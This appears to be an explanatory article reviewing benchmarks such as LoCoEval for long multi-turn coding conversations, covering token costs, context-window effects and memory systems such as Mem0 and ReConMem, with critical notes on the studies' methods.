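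Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative to repeating every test with people. Researchers would compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. With recorded coding sessions, researchers could also stop each replay just before the simulated user replies. The original user would look at the new agent's work and write the next message without seeing the simulator's version. Comparing the two would directly test whether the simulator reacts as the person would, including whether the person would have replied at all.

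## What happens when the conversation grows very long?

Models lose many of the details. Liu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with LoCoEval, a benchmark in which a simulated user mentions requirements over about 50 messages and then asks for the functions they describe. GPT-5 mini wrote about 35% of the functions correctly when given the whole conversation, and 64% when given a clean list of the requirements and the related code. Some methods that pick out relevant parts of the conversation did better than giving the model the full text, and used far fewer tokens.

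### Two kinds of length

Repository size doesn't determine conversation length. A SWE-bench item comes from a large project but has only one user message, while a developer could exchange 60 messages with an assistant about one small file. Repository size mainly affects how hard it is to find the right code. In a long conversation, the model also has to remember what the user said and which parts of it the user later changed.

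An agent's own steps also add text. Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that kept its full history used about 85,000 tokens per reply on CodeAssistBench. That total covers every model call behind a reply, so the model may never have had that many tokens in its context at once.

| Benchmark | User turns | Code or text involved |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIF-Bench, project tasks | up to 2 | 9,600 tokens on average, or 28,000 if the task needs other files |
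| SR-Eval, project tasks | 2 to 5 | about 11,500 characters per Python question, 6,800 per Java question |
| CodeAssistBench | about 4, limit 10 | existing projects |
| CodeFlowBench, GitHub part | up to 9 | descriptions of functions and the model's earlier code |
| MTAC-IFBench | 5 to 10 | a project that the agent builds |
| EvoCode-Bench | 5 to 15 | a project that the agent builds |
| SWE-Interact | 9.4 on average | existing projects |
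| LoCoBench-Agent | 10 to 22 on average, limit 50 | projects of 10,000 to 1 million tokens, nominally |
| SWE-Journey | 18.3 on average | existing projects |
| LoCoEval | 30 to 69 | existing projects, plus a conversation of roughly 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |

(The averages for SWE-Interact and SWE-Journey come from Deng and colleagues.)

Liu and colleagues say that earlier multi-turn benchmarks, including LoCoBench-Agent, CodeAssistBench and SR-Eval, have "generally short" contexts. The conversations are generally short. LoCoBench-Agent has the longest of the benchmarks they name, but it counts the assistant's messages as turns, so the user may speak only half as many times as the number of turns in the table. The text can also be short. A Python question in SR-Eval is roughly 3,000 tokens, including the code above the function. But LoCoBench-Agent's projects are too large to count as short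 contexts, at least at their advertised sizes.

LoCoEval's conversations are long for a coding benchmark, but those in the general chat benchmark from *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) can be much longer. They average 107 turns in the benchmark's smallest size and 7,757 in its largest, which holds 10 million tokens.

They are also longer than most real ones. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) examined 587,568 chats from April 2023 to July 2025 and found that 81% had a single turn and only 3% had ten or more. Sessions with coding agents seem to be longer, averaging about 13 user messages in *SWE-chat*, but that is still well below 50.

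### How LoCoEval builds a conversation

Liu and colleagues turned the single-shot tasks of DevEval into conversations in six steps:

1. They started with DevEval's 1,825 functions and discarded those that a model could write without a conversation. For each function, a search found the ten most similar pieces of project code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to write the function with their help. It passed the tests for 788 functions, which left 1,037.
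2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and some code analysis tools split each reference solution into pieces of information, such as the function's location, its parameters, the project code it uses and its handling of special cases. They also recorded which pieces depend on others. A rule for when `y` is zero, for example, makes sense only once the user has mentioned `y`.
3. They picked half of the pieces at random and created one to three false versions of each. A false version might name a similar file elsewhere in the project or change a rule.
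4. A program spread the pieces over an outline of 30 to 69 user messages. The false versions always come before the correct one, as if the user had changed their mind. Each outline covers one to four functions from the same project, along with unrelated topics and questions about the model's last reply.
5. During the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes each user message from the outline. It also sees the model's previous reply and a similar question from Stack Overflow, which should make the message sound more natural.
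6. At the end, the model has to list the topics of the conversation, list the final requirements for each function, and write each function when given only its name. DevEval's tests check the code.

In the online shop, the user might say in message 8 that `invoice_total` should round to two decimals, and in message 21 that it should use `round_price` instead. Messages about shipping, passwords and other functions come before, between and after these two. At the end, the user asks for `invoice_total`. A model that rounds to two decimals has recalled the instruction in message 8 but missed the correction in message 21.

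The benchmark has 128 conversations and 320 functions from 37 Python projects. Half of the conversations are single-hop, meaning the requirements for each function stay within one topic. The other half are multi-hop, meaning the requirements for each function are spread over two or three topics.

This tests memory more than it reproduces how developers work. The user discusses a function for dozens of messages before asking for the final version, whereas a developer would probably ask much earlier. The agent could then read many of the decisions in the code it had already written.

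The first step removes functions that a model can write, so it keeps any function whose tests nobody can pass. On one group's machines, 209 of DevEval's reference solutions failed their own tests. If all 209 are broken, they make up about a fifth of the 1,037 functions the filter kept. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem in SR-Eval by first removing the DevEval tasks whose tests failed.

### Why the tokens add up

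A language model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the harness normally sends it the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds $a$ tokens, the earlier text sent over $n$ turns comes to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(t-1)\,a = \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose a message and its reply together have 2,500 tokens. After 50 turns, the conversation is 125,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 3.1 million tokens of earlier text (2,500 × 1,225). An average conversation ends with six questions, and sending 125,000 tokens with each one brings the total to about 3.8 million. Liu and colleagues measured averages of 3.2 to 4.4 million, depending on the model and the subset.

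Total input tokens grow with the square of the number of turns, so a conversation twice as long costs about four times as much. At DeepSeek's price of $0.28 per million input tokens, one LoCoEval conversation costs a little over a dollar. Liu and colleagues call the token costs "prohibitive", which seems too strong for a professional developer, especially because many providers charge less for repeated input. But more expensive models, or agents that call the model many times per turn, would multiply the cost.

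### About half of the possible score

Some functions are easy to guess, and others are hard even with perfect information. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each result with two extremes. In the "empty" condition, the model gets only the final question and the ten most similar functions in the project. In the "oracle" condition, it gets the correct requirements and the code they refer to. The normalised score measures how far a method gets from the first to the second:

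$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{empty}}{\text{oracle} - \text{empty}}$$

For GPT-5 mini with the full conversation on the single-hop subset, this is

$$\frac{35.00 - 6.88}{63.75 - 6.88} = 49.4\%$$

The subset has 160 functions. The model wrote 11 correctly with no conversation, 56 with the full conversation and 102 with the oracle's information, so it gained 45 of a possible 91.

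The normalised score handles broken tests sensibly, because a function that nobody can pass lowers the oracle's score too. It also helps with functions that a model has memorised, which is a concern with DevEval. When Zhan and colleagues gave three models only the signatures and descriptions of 140 tasks that should have required project code, at least one model solved 24 of them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models lose more than half of their effective performance in long conversations. Forgetting may account for less of this loss than it seems, because the oracle also receives the exact project code that the requirements refer to, while the model with the full conversation gets the ten functions that look most like the current message. Some of that model's failures may come from missing code. Giving it the oracle's code along with the conversation would separate the two causes.

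The other two tasks show more directly what gets lost. GPT-5 mini listed the topics of the conversation well, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.89 on the two subsets, but scored only 0.44 and 0.39 for the requirements of each function. An LLM judge decided which items matched, so these scores are less certain than the test results, but the difference is large.

### A small window or a poor memory?

With the full conversation, GPT-5 mini (400,000-token context window) passed 35.3% of the functions, Qwen3-235B (256,000) 16.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 (128,000) 10.3%, averaged over both subsets. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models with larger windows are often better with long texts.

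The comparison mixes the effects of context window size and skill. When a conversation outgrows a model's window, the harness drops whole turns, so the model can't use any requirements they contained. The harness must have done this to DeepSeek in many of the longer conversations.

DeepSeek passed 56.6% of the functions when given the oracle's information, more than Qwen's 52.2%, so weak coding doesn't explain its low score. Truncation can't be the only problem in these conversations, because Qwen's window was large enough for nearly all of them and Qwen still solved fewer than a third as many functions as it did with the oracle. The models were about equally good at listing requirements, with average F1 scores of 0.41 for GPT-5 mini and 0.39 for each of the others, so GPT-5 mini's large lead in writing functions probably has another source.

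Qiu and colleagues report the opposite pattern in LoCoBench-Agent. Models with 128,000-token windows scored higher on its measure of memory than models with 1-million-token windows, although all six scored between 0.32 and 0.37. Qiu and colleagues conclude that good summaries matter more than a large window. But their harness starts shortening files when the window is 40% full, which is about 51,000 tokens for the smaller window and 400,000 for the larger one, so the models worked with different amounts of shortened text. The models also differ in many other ways.

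Neither study changes the context window while keeping the model the same. Liu and colleagues could easily limit GPT-5 mini to 128,000 tokens, or report results separately for the conversations that fit into DeepSeek's window.

### Retrieval and memory systems

Instead of sending everything, a harness can select what the model sees. Liu and colleagues tested four existing methods:

- **Simple retrieval** finds the five earlier user messages that most resemble the new one and sends them with their replies.
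- **MemGPT** moves information between the model's input and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.
- **LD-Agent** keeps a record of events and a profile of the people in the conversation.
- **Mem0** extracts short facts after each turn, updates or deletes old ones that they affect, and looks up the most relevant facts when a new message arrives.

The last three are memory systems, which store information outside the model. All four methods also receive the ten functions most similar to each message.

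The table gives the percentage of functions that passed, averaged over both subsets. The token counts, from Yang and colleagues, are averages for the three models.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation ("empty") | 7.2% | 5.6% | 3.1% | – |
| Full conversation | 35.3% | 10.3% | 16.3% | 3.9 million |
| Simple retrieval | 38.8% | 26.3% | 17.5% | 0.8 million |
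| MemGPT | 9.4% | 11.6% | 19.7% | 3.6 million |
| LD-Agent | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 0.3 million |
| Mem0 | 30.6% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 0.6 million |
| Liu and colleagues' Mem0 variant | 40.0% | 34.7% | 25.0% | 1.1 million |
| Correct requirements and code ("oracle") | 63.8% | 56.6% | 52.2% | – |

Simple retrieval sent only five of about 50 turns, but it did slightly better than the full conversation with two models and much better with DeepSeek. It probably works because the final question names the function, so earlier messages about that function look similar to the question. Retrieval also keeps the user's exact words, while a memory system may lose a detail when it rewrites them.

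The memory systems did poorly overall. MemGPT used almost as many tokens as the full conversation, and on the single-hop subset GPT-5 mini solved one function fewer with it than with no conversation. Mem0 worked fairly well with GPT-5 mini but was nearly useless with the other two models. These systems were designed for general chat, and Liu and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, so better tuning might have helped.

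Their own variant, Mem0ᴿ, stores each memory as a short text with the location of the code it refers to. When it finds a memory that invoices must use the shop's rounding function, it can also fetch `round_price` from `money.py`. If the location is incomplete, it looks for the closest match. The variant beat simple retrieval in five of the six combinations of model and subset. The exception was GPT-5 mini on the single-hop subset, where simple retrieval passed 40.6% and the variant 37.5%. Liu and colleagues designed the variant after seeing how the other methods failed on LoCoEval and then tested it on the same benchmark, which may have given it some advantage.

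There is a mistake in how the paper defines its compression ratio. The printed formula divides a method's tokens by those of the full conversation, so a method that uses a fifth of the tokens would score 0.2. But the paper reports 5.7× for simple retrieval with GPT-5 mini and says that higher is better. The reported numbers are the inverse of the formula:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{input tokens of the full conversation}}{\text{input tokens of the method}}$$

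Yang and colleagues print it this way round.

### Does length itself do the damage?

Liu and colleagues compared conversations of 30 to 39 turns with those of 60 to 69. The normalised score fell by 56% with the full conversation, by 58% with simple retrieval and by 27% with the Mem0 variant. The decline was statistically significant for every method except LD-Agent, whose score was already low in the shorter conversations. The number of functions in a conversation had no significant effect.

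The mix of conversations with one, two, three and four functions is the same at every length, so the number of functions doesn't explain the decline. The longer conversations might still contain functions with more requirements, though the normalised score should correct for part of that difference. DeepSeek also lost more text to truncation as conversations grew.

Scores can fall in much shorter conversations. In a small experiment by Rawal and colleagues, three models worked on 50 tasks as a single request and then as conversations of up to ten turns. The average share of tasks with correct and secure code fell from 52.0% in one turn to 44.7% in three, 42.7% in five, 39.3% in seven and 38.7% in ten, with more than half of the drop occurring by the third turn.

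Newer models may cope better at this scale. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested general instruction following in 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models kept track of their instructions as conversations grew from four to ten turns, but scores fell when they had to satisfy more instructions at once. However, the tasks aren't about code, and ten turns are far fewer than LoCoEval's minimum of 30.

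### ReConMem: linking what was said to the code

ReConMem, which Yang and colleagues presented in November 2026, takes the idea behind the Mem0 variant further. It keeps two connected stores, one for short statements from the conversation and one for the files, classes, functions and variables they refer to. It updates the stores after each turn:

1. A language model extracts statements worth keeping and the code names that go with them.
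2. An ordinary program matches each name to a real place in the project, and drops the name if it finds none.
3. The language model decides whether each statement is new, changes an old one or cancels it, and links statements on related subjects.

When the next message arrives, ReConMem searches the statements for similar text. To search the code, it uses a piece of code from the assistant's earlier replies that resembles the message, or the message itself if nothing is similar enough. It then follows the links from what it has found, first within each store and then between the two. It gives the model functions in full but reduces classes and files to outlines to save space.

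In the shop, a request to change how invoices treat refunds might lead to an old statement about refunded lines. The links could then bring in `invoice_total` and a related statement about rounding, even if the request doesn't mention either.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 variant | ReConMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3% | 34.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.3% | 25.0% | 39.7% |

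With ReConMem, DeepSeek and Qwen closed about three-quarters of the gap between the empty condition and the oracle, and matched or beat GPT-5 mini. This is further evidence that their low scores with the full conversation came from how they received the information rather than from weak coding. For GPT-5 mini, ReConMem was no better than the Mem0 variant (126 functions against 128) and hardly better than simple retrieval (124).

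Yang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Qwen as the model. Removing the links lowered the pass rate by 7.5 points on the single-hop subset and 10.6 on the multi-hop subset. Removing direct searches of the stored code lowered it by 10.0 and 6.9 points. Removing searches with earlier code lowered it by only 1.9 and 3.8 points, or three and six functions out of 160. The outlines had little effect on accuracy but saved many tokens.

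In an evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the text ReConMem retrieved still fully supported only 76.7% of the requirements for the average function. A single missing requirement can make a function fail, so these gaps alone could explain many of the remaining errors.

ReConMem used 55% to 79% fewer tokens than sending the full conversation, although almost 40% of the tokens it used went into maintaining its memory. Early in a conversation, there is little history to leave out, so ReConMem can use more tokens than sending everything. Between turns 10 and 60, the tokens it used per turn less than doubled, while sending the full conversation took more and more tokens as the history grew.

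CodeAssistBench has real questions and much shorter conversations. ReConMem's gain of 11 correct answers out of 268 is small enough to be luck, particularly with such an unreliable judge. The improvement is more convincing if partly correct answers also count, since the total rises from 162 to 192. ReConMem used 12% more tokens per question than the full history, as expected in conversations of about four turns.

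The result is useful because Yang and colleagues had tuned ReConMem's settings on LoCoEval and reused them here unchanged. But the memory is empty when the assistant writes its first reply, so ReConMem can't have improved any answer that was complete in that reply. Comparing only the questions that needed a second reply would show ReConMem's effect more clearly.

### Which models have been tested?

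All the published LoCoEval results seem to come from three 2025 models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The results also all come from Beihang University in Beijing, and three people worked on both papers. Liu and colleagues say their budget limited them to affordable models. Yang and colleagues tested ReConMem on CodeAssistBench only with Qwen.

It is therefore unknown how much the strongest models of late 2026 forget over 50 turns. GPT-5 mini, which did best when given the full conversation, gained the least from ReConMem, so a stronger model might gain even less accuracy from a memory system. The memory system could still save tokens, because resending a conversation uses the same number of tokens however well the model reads it.
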